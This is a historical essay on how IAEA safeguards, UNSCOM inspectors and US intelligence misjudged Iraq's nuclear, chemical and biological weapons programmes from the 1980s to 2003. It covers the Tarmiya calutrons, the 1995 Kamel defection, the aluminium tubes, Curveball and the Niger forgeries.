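Until 1991 the IAEA's knowledge of Iraq came from two inspections a year at Tuwaitha. According to Thorne, a former member of the Action Team, inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel-fabrication laboratory and a store, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was running its prototype separators in other buildings on the site. The agency would have needed a special inspection to see those buildings, and Davis and Kay write that it had never asked for one anywhere.

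Up to the start of the war, the IAEA had found no diversion of the material it monitored. This finding was correct for the reactor fuel, because Iraq had not yet dissolved any of it.

### What the intelligence agencies believed

American analysts did suspect that Iraq wanted a bomb. According to the press report *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, they believed before the war that a crash effort might produce one crude device in less than a year, but that Iraq was 5 to 10 years from being able to make more. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a similar belief in early 1990 that Iraq was unlikely to succeed before 1995 without significant foreign help. There was reportedly no evidence of direct foreign support at the time, although Stemmler had delivered his drawings about 18 months earlier.

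These dates are fairly close to Albright's later estimate, and the date for a crash effort looks fairly accurate. But the agencies badly misjudged the programme's size and methods. Davis and Kay estimated that it had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, with equipment and staff worth perhaps 5 to 10 billion dollars. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, a paper published by Stanford University, describes the programme as suspected but "grossly underestimated and misunderstood".

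The bombing campaign shows how little the attackers knew. They thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant, and first hit it with a few rockets from an aircraft diverted from another mission. They realised that it mattered only when reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of the building, and they then destroyed it and its twin in large raids. They never bombed Rashdiya, the centre of the centrifuge work.

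### How the programme came to light

After the war the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapon material and facilities, and gave the IAEA the right to inspect anywhere. A new UN body, UNSCOM, would assist the IAEA and deal with Iraq's other banned weapons. On 18 April 1991 Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. Nine days later it submitted a longer declaration, which left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Rashdiya and the weapon-design centre at Al Atheer, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

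The first inspectors arrived in mid-May. Iraqi staff showed them where Iraq had buried used reactor fuel in farmland, but the suspect buildings were empty, and someone had scattered rubble to hide what had gone on there. Iraq said the plant at Tarmiya made transformers. The inspectors thought this didn't fit the plant's enormous electricity supply or its rows of identical electrical cabinets, but they left without working out what the plant was for.

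The explanation came from outside the inspection team. While the team was in Iraq, a defector who said he was an electrical engineer described a huge electromagnetic separation project. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the wartime American calutron programme then studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya.

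A second team set out in June to find the discs, which were parts of the magnets. On 23 June Iraqi officials kept the team out of a military camp, and when they let it in three days later, the equipment was gone. On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp, near Fallujah. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove through local villages, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while Iraqi security men fired shots. Iraq was asked to produce the trucks, but it assembled a substitute convoy and gave the inspectors two days to examine it.

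Under a Security Council deadline, Iraq admitted on 7 July to enriching uranium by electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical methods. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium, some of it bought from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. It still denied trying to build a weapon. In September, inspectors acting on intelligence searched two buildings in Baghdad and found reports on an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze its nuclear core. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days before agreeing that both sides could copy the papers. About 70,000 pages went to Vienna, and in October Iraq admitted to weapons research.

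### Why they missed it

The IAEA safeguarded only declared nuclear material in Iraq, as Davis and Kay write. People often blame its legal mandate, but the law did not oblige the agency to assume that an undeclared building was innocent. Trevor Findlay, writing in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit (2022), recalls that South Africa proposed restricting safeguards to declared material during the negotiations of the early 1970s. Governments rejected the proposal because a state that meant to cheat could leave things off its declaration.

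Findlay puts more weight on habit. Inspectors assumed that a state planning to build a bomb was unlikely to join the treaty and negotiate safeguards. No country had yet committed a major deliberate violation, and nobody had trained inspectors to look for signs of one. The rules also barred them from using press reports in their assessments, even reports of Iraqi nuclear smuggling. Special inspections had gone unused for so long that officials considered them too politically sensitive to request.

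Other people held clues that never reached the inspectors. Gsponer says he warned about electromagnetic separation at a treaty conference in 1980, naming Iraq, but could not interest disarmament specialists. A European foundry cast the calutrons' iron cores in rough form for Iraq's State Electric Establishment, and Iraqi workshops did the final machining that would have revealed their purpose. By 1990, West German officials were suspicious enough that a company cancelled a second round of training for Iraqis. Governments were reluctant to give the IAEA intelligence that might expose their sources, and the agency would probably have refused it because its directors had a policy against working with intelligence services.

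Erkman and colleagues conclude from such clues that Western governments knew about the programme and let it continue because it was useful to them. Davis and Kay allow that American support for Iraq in its war with Iran may have made things easier for the programme. But the air campaign is strong evidence against the idea that governments understood what Iraq was doing. A diverted aircraft made the first attack on Tarmiya, and an air force that knew what the site was would have planned that attack in advance.

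The clues were also hard to interpret because almost everyone expected a bomb-maker to choose a different technology. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider electromagnetic separation a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. The countries that controlled nuclear exports thought nobody would use the method, so they did not restrict equipment for it, which made its use hard to spot. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because the purchases would attract attention. Albright found that Iraq had worked on diffusion for years, but Iraq's 1981 evaluation confirms that export controls had influenced its choices.

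Wider access would have helped, but less than it might seem. Baute (2004) argued in *Timeline Iraq* that if inspectors had held the powers of the later Additional Protocol, Iraq could not have done most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for Tuwaitha, which inspectors already visited. But the first team at Tarmiya had far greater powers and still needed a defector's account and help from people who had worked on calutrons to understand what it had seen.

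### Did safeguards do what they were designed to do?

The IAEA's defenders reply that its only job was to monitor declared material, and that it did this. The Office of Technology Assessment gave this view some support, writing that member states had implicitly assigned the agency this narrower task and had not given it the political backing or money to search for hidden plants.

There is also evidence that safeguards restrained Iraq. It spent more than a billion dollars on enrichment while its reactor fuel contained enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. A 1987 planning study calculated that using 1.7 tonnes of low-enriched uranium would move the date for producing enough highly enriched uranium for a first bomb from about January 1993 to August 1991. Iraq had almost exactly that amount under safeguards but did not use it. It may have feared detection, though Jafar said that Tarmiya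 was not yet ready to use the material in August 1990.

Inspectors missed some activity even at declared sites. Iraq secretly irradiated its own fuel in the Soviet-supplied reactor and separated about 3 grams of plutonium from it, in breach of its safeguards agreement. The safeguards were designed to detect 8 kilograms, so nobody could have expected them to detect such a small amount.

The crash plan is harder to excuse, because it involved the material that inspectors were counting. At one element a day, Iraq could have dissolved the 107 fresh and lightly used elements in three and a half months. They held about 22 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly less than a significant quantity but more than Iraq planned to put in a bomb. The agency aimed to detect such a diversion within one to three months, but inspectors visited only twice a year, so Iraq could have started just after one visit and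 finished well before the next. The fresh elements alone held less than half a significant quantity, which may explain why the visits were so infrequent.

Iraq's undeclared material put it in violation however one reads the inspectors' powers, so the defence of the safeguards system is weakest there. Safeguards worked as governments and officials had come to run them, but the text allowed broader use. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, inspectors would probably have kept finding the fuel in place at Tuwaitha while engineers filled Tarmiya with separators.

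## Why did a disarmed Iraq look guilty?

In July 1991, the month Iraq admitted to enriching uranium, Saddam Hussein ordered Hussein Kamel to destroy much of Iraq's undeclared arsenal. Iraqi units did so in secret and left few records. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the American-led Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, concludes that Iraq had essentially no militarily significant stocks left by the mid-1990s. American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, but these were left over from the 1980s.

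By destroying its weapons in secret, Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire. Security Council Resolution 687, which set those terms, required Iraq to give up its weapons "under international supervision" and made relief from trade sanctions depend on its doing so. Iraq badly needed that relief because before the war it had imported about 70 per cent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's advisers, later said that the secret destruction had done Iraq as much harm as the decision to invade Kuwait.

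Iraq probably saw an incomplete declaration as a shortcut. Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), he could reasonably have assumed that the new inspectors would make a few visits and certify Iraq, much as earlier ones had. Kamel persuaded him to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about. Destroying the rest would then make Iraq's claim to have no other weapons true, leaving only its account of the past false.

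Inspectors were checking the past as well, and Iraq could no longer document it. How suspicious that should have made them depends on what they expected of an innocent state. Suppose they thought it equally likely that Iraq had kept some weapons or destroyed them all. Suppose also that nine in ten states that had destroyed everything could show convincing records, while only one in ten that had kept weapons could fake them. A failure to produce records would then raise the probability of hidden weapons to

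(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90 per cent

If a disarmed Iraq were just as likely as an armed one to have no records, the probability would stay at 50 per cent. The second assumption was closer to the truth, but inspectors could not have known that without knowing how Iraq had disarmed.

### UNSCOM at work

After the war, UNSCOM and IAEA inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere without notice, take samples and photographs, question staff and install cameras. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker, 1996), written by a former UNSCOM inspector, describes how this worked in practice. Governments lent experts for two weeks or more, and teams ranged from three people to over fifty. From September 1991, an American U-2 aircraft photographed the places UNSCOM wanted to see. On surprise inspections, teams took roundabout routes so that their Iraqi escorts would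 not guess where they were going.

Inspectors still needed to be told where to look, and Iraq's declarations were a poor guide. Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew, then admitted only that much. When inspectors caught them out, they made another partial admission and described it as complete. American officials called this "cheat and retreat". Tucker observed that the declarations increasingly resembled Western intelligence assessments. Such a declaration provides almost no evidence that it is complete, because Iraq would have written the same thing whether or not it had hidden weapons.

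Inspectors did better when they looked for details that didn't fit Iraq's account. Iraq claimed that only ten scientists had worked on biological warfare, and only on defence. UNSCOM noticed that the programme seemed to have top officials and technicians but no middle managers, and it eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. Iraq also said it was making a bacterial pesticide and animal feed at its Al Hakam plant. The plant's spray drier could produce particles so fine that they would hang in the air and reach deep into the lungs instead of settling on crops. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had built Al Hakam to make biological weapons, and UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996.

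On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to producing biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings that were captured in 2003, quotes from a discussion that May in which Kamel told Saddam it was in Iraq's interest to stay silent about the weapons themselves. Iraq had already destroyed the agents he was talking about, so he was concealing a past programme.

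### The defection

In August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, who were Saddam's daughters. Within days he was telling UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about biological warheads, the crash programme to build a nuclear bomb and Iraq's illicit purchasing network in Europe. He also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons.

Nobody in Baghdad knew how much Kamel would reveal. The National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, hurriedly listed what he knew and how much of it Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, an officer of the Special Republican Guard was moving truckloads of hidden weapons documents out of Baghdad. He had orders to burn them and had destroyed about a quarter when someone thought of blaming Kamel. The trucks then drove overnight to Kamel's chicken farm, and officials invited the head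 of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekéus, to see the documents they claimed to have found there. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though somebody had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

In 2004, the CIA judged that the handover had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment had ended the same year as the handover. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, still kept drawings and components buried in his garden until 2003. But Iraq was now mostly telling the truth. This helped it little, because UNSCOM had learned that Iraq had successfully deceived it for four years, on orders from its leaders. UNSCOM had less reason than before to believe the next declaration, and it began to investigate the concealment itself.

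### Two disputes in 1998

Inspectors had no records of the 1991 destruction, so they had to study its debris. They took samples from the remains of missile warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with chemical agents, and laboratories found breakdown products of nerve agents, in particular VX. An American test in February 1998 confirmed the result, but French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Iraq said that someone had tampered with the samples. Al-Sa'adi later said this was when Iraqi officials lost faith in UNSCOM.

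On 18 July 1998 inspectors at air force headquarters found a paper recording the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran. It could have helped them reconcile the number of weapons Iraq had made with the number it had used or destroyed. Iraqi officials took it out of the chief inspector's hands. They apparently feared that Iran would use such documents to claim reparations, a motive that had nothing to do with keeping chemical weapons. A court then imprisoned a brigadier for failing to hide the paper when he had had more than an hour to do so. Saddam set up a committee to purge similar records from Iraq's weapons factories, and it destroyed more of the evidence that might have cleared him.

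Iraq suspended cooperation with inspectors in August, halted all of UNSCOM's work in October and backed down in November under threat of attack. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq's conduct had prevented any progress. The inspectors left that day, and American and British aircraft were bombing Iraq by the next morning. *Regime Strategic Intent* judges that the breakdown would probably have happened whether or not Iraq still had the weapons.

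### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq could not reveal more about its past programmes without proving that its earlier declarations had been false and making relief from sanctions less likely. But if it went on denying them, the gaps in its account remained and sanctions stayed in place. By 1995 it was too late for Iraq to avoid this dilemma, which it would not have faced if it had told the truth in April 1991.

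She adds that Saddam had a principal-agent problem: he depended on subordinates who had their own fears and interests. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a seminar she gave, reports that he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, yet officials went on acting as if they had something to hide. They worried that a new disclosure would anger him even if he had authorised it. Scientists who had obeyed the 1991 order to take papers home now had to hand them over, which would show that they had kept them. Iraq's weapons ministry made its staff sign statements that they had no such documents, with death as the penalty for lying.

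The Survey Group's evidence supports her. After inspectors left in 1998, the National Monitoring Directorate kept enforcing the UN's rules inside Iraq, and the weapons ministry hid its purchases of dual-use equipment from it. The ministry also rebuilt banned missile-production equipment, including a 300-gallon mixer, which the Directorate destroyed in 2002. According to their minister, some scientists did forbidden research without his knowledge. An outsider who detected any of this would naturally have assumed that Saddam was hiding it from the UN, when in some cases his officials were hiding it from each other.

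*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of this account but objects that it puts too much blame on Iraq's internal muddle. A threat can work only if the target believes that complying will end the punishment, and Iraq had less and less reason to believe that. In a recorded meeting in August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said she disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. She called for a successor government, arguing that Saddam's intentions would never be peaceful. In October 1998 Congress made his removal official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

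This explains why Iraq gave up in 1998 better than it explains why it lied in 1991, when the Security Council had just offered to lift sanctions in exchange for disarmament. The chapter attributes the lying to Iraqi leaders' fear that each confession would give the United States a reason to attack and make it harder for France and Russia to defend them. That is plausible, and the recordings support it, but it leaves the chapter's argument quite close to Braut-Hegghammer's.

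Albright's statement also changed what Iraq had to prove. No declaration could have shown that Saddam's intentions were peaceful, and they may well not have been peaceful. Several of his closest officials believed he would have restarted weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and he told scientists to keep their knowledge in their heads. But the Survey Group found no written plan, and much of the officials' testimony was inference. Jafar, the former head of Iraq's enrichment work, expected a revival but never heard Saddam explicitly say there would be one. He said keeping the scientists in the country was the only preparation Iraq had made. Another minister recalled Saddam saying that Iraq would not return to its old programmes if the Security Council kept its promise of a Middle East free of such weapons.

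### Was Saddam bluffing?

A rival explanation, usually called "deterrence by doubt", is that Saddam wanted people to doubt that he had disarmed. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s, and that fear of his arsenal had kept the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. With the arsenal gone, he may have used that doubt in its place to deter Iran.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, a 2008 paper by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models a weak state that may have weapons and a strong state that may attack it. By refusing inspections, the weak state can get some of the protection that weapons would give without paying for them. This makes it less likely to build any, but the strong state must then decide whether to attack without knowing whether the weak state is armed.

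Iraq had more than one potential attacker, which makes bluffing harder. Suppose that Iran would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed Iraq and lose 4 by attacking an armed one. It would stay away if it thought the probability of Iraqi weapons was above

1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20 per cent

Suppose a 20 per cent chance that Iraq had the weapons was enough to deter Iran, and the United States would attack only if it thought the chance was above 50 per cent. Saddam would be safe from both as long as each put the chance between those figures. If the United States came to fear missing a weapon more and its threshold fell to 10 per cent, any doubt strong enough to deter Iran would provoke an American attack. Lake, in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, also emphasises how hard it was for Saddam to send the right signal to several audiences at once.

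Saddam's actual motive is harder to establish. The evidence for a bluff comes largely from prisoners. *Regime Strategic Intent* reports that Saddam thought the UN's failure to reach a verdict made Iran hesitate. A former minister said Saddam's ego kept him from admitting he had no banned weapons. Saddam's cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid said Saddam had wanted to avoid looking weak, though the same report says al-Majid never gave his questioners substantial information. RFE/RL, citing Duelfer's findings, reported that many senior officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had banned weapons. Either a bluff or ordinary secrecy would explain their confusion.

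The same witnesses also gave evidence against the idea that Saddam was bluffing. Al-Majid said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, and the former minister said that he never spoke openly of bluffing. In public his government kept denying that it had the weapons, which would have weakened any bluff meant to frighten a neighbour. Between 1998 and 2003, Iraqi leaders also saw Iran as a long-term danger, not an imminent one. *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new evidence in the captured recordings that Saddam was bluffing to deter his neighbours or his own people. Shortly before the break with inspectors in 1998, Saddam told his advisers he was afraid they might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, and said, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

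The recordings deserve more weight than the interrogations because the speakers were making plans, not explaining themselves to their captors. They suggest that Saddam's main concerns were sanctions and punishment. But Saddam was secretive, so the recordings can't rule out a private motive, and he may have been content to let Iran keep wondering. Iraq's greater openness before the 2003 invasion doesn't show whether he had been bluffing. Spaniel argues in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva that, with 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, Saddam had to put the United States ahead of Iran. That could explain why he would drop a bluff, but he would have had just as much reason to open up if he had never bluffed.

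### What inspection gives away

Saddam compared inspections to a blow to a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran learning Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. Such remarks fit a fear that inspectors would show an enemy where to strike at least as well as they fit a bluff, which people often cite them to prove. The fear is a simpler explanation, and even a state with no banned weapons could share it.

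This worry was especially acute in Iraq because the people who had hidden the weapons also guarded the president. The Special Security Organization protected Saddam and his palaces, monitored the loyalty of important military units and, in the early 1990s, helped coordinate the concealment of weapons and documents. To investigate the concealment, UNSCOM therefore had to investigate Saddam's bodyguards. Two senior officers later said that Saddam's son Qusay had ordered staff to hide certain papers, including Saddam's orders, war plans, staff lists and anything about the family, whenever inspectors came. Officers kept these papers at home until the inspectors had gone. Anyone who saw an officer leaving with a box of them could reasonably have suspected that it held missile designs.

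*Sanctions with Inspectors* points out that even a list of former weapons sites was much like a list of targets for air strikes. Iraq also had some reason to suspect UNSCOM. UNSCOM's rules forbade inspectors to take instructions from any government, but Tucker thought that national interests influenced many of them, if only unconsciously. By early 1998 Iraq had intercepted UN communications and learned from them that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to plant spying devices in Iraq. Iraq spied on the inspectors too. It bugged their hotel rooms and tried to recruit them, partly to find out which site they would visit next.

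The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem has prevented many agreements, and Iraq is one of their cases. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, a state may refuse inspection even if it is willing to disarm. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, agreed special rules with Iraq for visits to presidential sites. Tension eased for a few months, but the rules did not settle who would see the inspectors' notes afterwards.

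Refusing access is weaker evidence of guilt when the accuser is also a likely attacker. It is still some evidence, since a state hiding weapons in a palace would raise the same objection. Fear for Saddam's safety explains the confrontations of 1996 to 1998 much better than it explains four years of lies about anthrax.

### Why inspectors believed South Africa

South Africa also disarmed in secret. It had built seven nuclear explosive devices, and by 1991 it had dismantled them and destroyed most of the records. In 1993 it announced this and invited the IAEA to visit every site involved. Kelley (2023), who inspected both countries, compares them in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. A handful of people settled the question of South Africa's weapons through cooperative visits, while a huge UN operation was struggling in Iraq.

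Secrecy and missing records cannot explain the difference between Iraq and South Africa, because both countries had them. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and kept quiet about its former weapons for nearly two years. But it admitted to them before inspectors forced it to, so they had less reason to suspect that it was hiding something else.

It also still had the highly enriched uranium from its dismantled bombs, which inspectors could check against what the country had produced. Kelley says that this accounting was complicated but well within the IAEA's abilities, whereas verifying the destruction of actual weapons was not. Iraq could offer no comparable accounting for biological agents, which can be grown again from a small sample. Yet Kelley reports that the IAEA was eventually able to document thoroughly that Iraq had no nuclear programme left, even though the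 government and its reputation for lying were the same. This suggests that measurable material can make up for a good deal of distrust, at least among inspectors.

Politics also helped South Africa, which was going through radical internal change and saw disarmament as in its own interest. Foreign governments accepted that explanation, and none was threatening to bomb the sites South Africa opened or to keep up sanctions until its leader fell. After the inspections, South Africa could keep its highly enriched uranium under ordinary safeguards, while the IAEA and later the United States removed tonnes of nuclear material from Iraq.

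Two countries are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most. The early confession and the surviving uranium probably did the most to persuade inspectors, and the political change probably did the most to persuade governments. Iraq could have confessed early and kept its records, but after 1998 it could not have received the same welcome from the United States, whose official policy was to replace Iraq's government.

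## How did governments come to believe in Iraqi weapons that did not exist?

When inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, American intelligence agencies lost their best source on its weapons. They had no agents inside the country reporting on them, so they relied on satellite photographs, intercepted purchases, defectors and whatever foreign services chose to share. Their conclusions were cautious at first. In December 2000 they still thought Iraq had taken no major steps to revive its nuclear programme, and through 2001 they saw no evidence of large-scale chemical weapons production.

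By October 2002 most of them believed that Iraq was doing both. They set this out in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgement by the US intelligence agencies. Democratic senators had asked for it in September, when a vote on Iraq looked likely. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), officials began work around 12 September, took much of the text from earlier papers and spent one day in meetings to settle disagreements. They did not show the estimate to outside experts, who a senior official later said would only have been "an amen chorus". They approved and printed it on 1 October.

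### The October 2002 estimate

The White House released parts of the estimate in July 2003. In the CIA's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the agencies put Iraq's chemical weapons at 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, much of it made in the past year. Earlier estimates had been 10 to 100 tonnes. They thought most of the biological programme was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War, and that it included mobile factories. Most agencies also believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They attached these levels of confidence:

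| Confidence | Judgement |
|---|---|
| High | Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles, and was continuing or expanding all its programmes |
| High | Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of obtaining enough weapons-grade material |
| Moderate | Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 |
| Low | When Saddam would use his weapons, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda |

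The agencies also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of these programmes, though they admitted they lacked specific information on many key aspects of them.

Three offices dissented on particular points. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) thought Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but it found no compelling case that he had a full programme and declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, rejected the main evidence for the nuclear judgement but accepted the judgement itself. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was designing its small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. Nobody formally dissented from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

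The public version of the US intelligence estimate was worded with more certainty than the classified one. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), published that October, began "Iraq has continued". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks this and other wording that the public version left out.

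### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across. American intelligence learned of the attempt in March 2001, and analysts obtained samples when authorities abroad seized a shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors, the cylinders that spin uranium gas.

The WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found in its *Case Study* of Iraq that the tubes had exactly the dimensions and alloy of those in an Iraqi artillery rocket, the Nasser 81. Iraq had declared that rocket to the IAEA in 1996, and the Department of Energy had circulated the rocket's measurements in August 2001. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists on such weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, and the CIA treated that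 opinion as expert support. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they hadn't known the Nasser's dimensions.

Iraq had copied the rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. It also ran spin tests without inviting the Department of Energy. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee.

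All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* enrich uranium. They would have done it badly. Iraq's prototype from before the Gulf War had four to five times the capacity of a centrifuge built from these tubes, and a bomb a year would have taken 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines. What mattered was how likely Iraq was to order these particular tubes for each purpose. Suppose an analyst began 80 per cent sure that any such purchase was nuclear, but thought an order for rockets ten times as likely to specify exactly these tubes. The probability of a nuclear purpose should then have fallen to

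(0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 29 per cent

CIA analysts instead described the rocket explanation as an Iraqi cover story. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets. Their unusually fine tolerances had seemed suspicious, but Iraqi engineers had probably tightened the specifications to try to make the rockets more accurate, or to appear busy to a demanding minister.

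### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer with the code name Curveball supplied nearly all the evidence for mobile biological factories. He had sought asylum abroad and told his story to German intelligence, which the commission did not name. Between January 2000 and September 2001, American military intelligence passed on almost 100 reports from him without trying to check whether he was reliable. Its officials thought checking him was the analysts' job. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, saying he refused to speak to Americans.

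An American official met Curveball once, in May 2000, for a medical check. Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had told the Americans he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. When satellite photographs showed a wall across the route his mobile factories supposedly took, analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

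The estimate cited several sources for its claim about the mobile factories. Three people besides Curveball had provided one report each. Military intelligence had already warned that one of the three was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, which was used again. Another recanted in October 2003.

In the autumn of 2002 a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that Germany would deny having said so. At a heated meeting that December, the division chief's staff argued against relying on Curveball. They lost to an analyst who pointed to the technical detail in his reports and to partial corroboration. One of the staff objected that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, but this did not change the outcome.

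On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's director, George Tenet, and Tenet's deputy before the speech, but both denied it. The WMD Commission was confident that some doubts had reached the deputy but found no evidence that anyone had passed them to Powell, who had spent days trying to remove weak claims from his text.

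Investigators in Iraq later found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret project began. He claimed to have witnessed an accident in 1998 that killed 12 people, but travel records showed he had been out of the country. The CIA did not question him until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports that May. Two trailers that American forces had taken for the factories he had described were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

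### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about it. A former prime minister told him he knew of no such contract, but recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to expand trade. He took this to mean uranium, and let the matter drop because of UN sanctions.

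In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents about the alleged sale. INR, which had already called the African claims "highly dubious" in the estimate, soon warned that these papers might be fake. The CIA did not examine them closely for months. On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam had recently sought uranium from Africa.

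Once the IAEA had copies of the documents, it quickly saw that they were forgeries. The signatures and letterhead were wrong, and one document referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were forged, and the CIA agreed four days later (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

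The forgeries became a famous scandal but had little influence on the estimate, which left African uranium out of its main judgements. Only the Department of Energy gave it much weight. The British government maintained that its own claim had other support. In 2004 a British committee of inquiry under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, accepted this and called the claim well-founded because several sources had reported Iraqi interest in buying uranium. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

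### The supposed chemical transports

From March 2002, satellite photographs showed trucks moving material to and from Iraqi ammunition depots. Some were a distinctive type of tanker that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts also noticed other possible signs of chemical weapons at about 11 sites, such as unusual guards and, at one site, scraped topsoil. They inferred from the tankers that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons. They took the large number of movements to mean that the army already had such weapons in its supply system, and concluded that Iraq must therefore have started making them again.

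The agencies had high confidence in the result, but each step added its own uncertainty. If each was 80 per cent likely, given the one before, the chance that all three were right was

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 per cent

The increase in truck movements may not have been real either. The United States had more than doubled its photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and expanded it again in March 2002, when the new activity seemed to begin. Analysts were seeing trucks at depots that nobody had regularly photographed before, and some analysts did not know that the coverage had changed.

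Some chemical weapons analysts sometimes doubted that Iraq had large stocks, but the reports of mobile biological factories eased their doubts. One told the WMD Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological warfare] confidence". Curveball's stories therefore supported the judgements about both biological and chemical weapons. After the war, investigators inspected two of the most suspicious sites and found no chemical weapons. Government imagery analysts reviewed one of them, a barracks at Al Musayyib, and concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply. Tankers of that kind could also have been carrying water or standing by for fires.

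### What the inspectors found

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. UNMOVIC, the UN body that had replaced UNSCOM, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. By its own count, it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had not been inspected before, and it withdrew in March 2003. The IAEA, which handled nuclear questions, had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites by 7 March.

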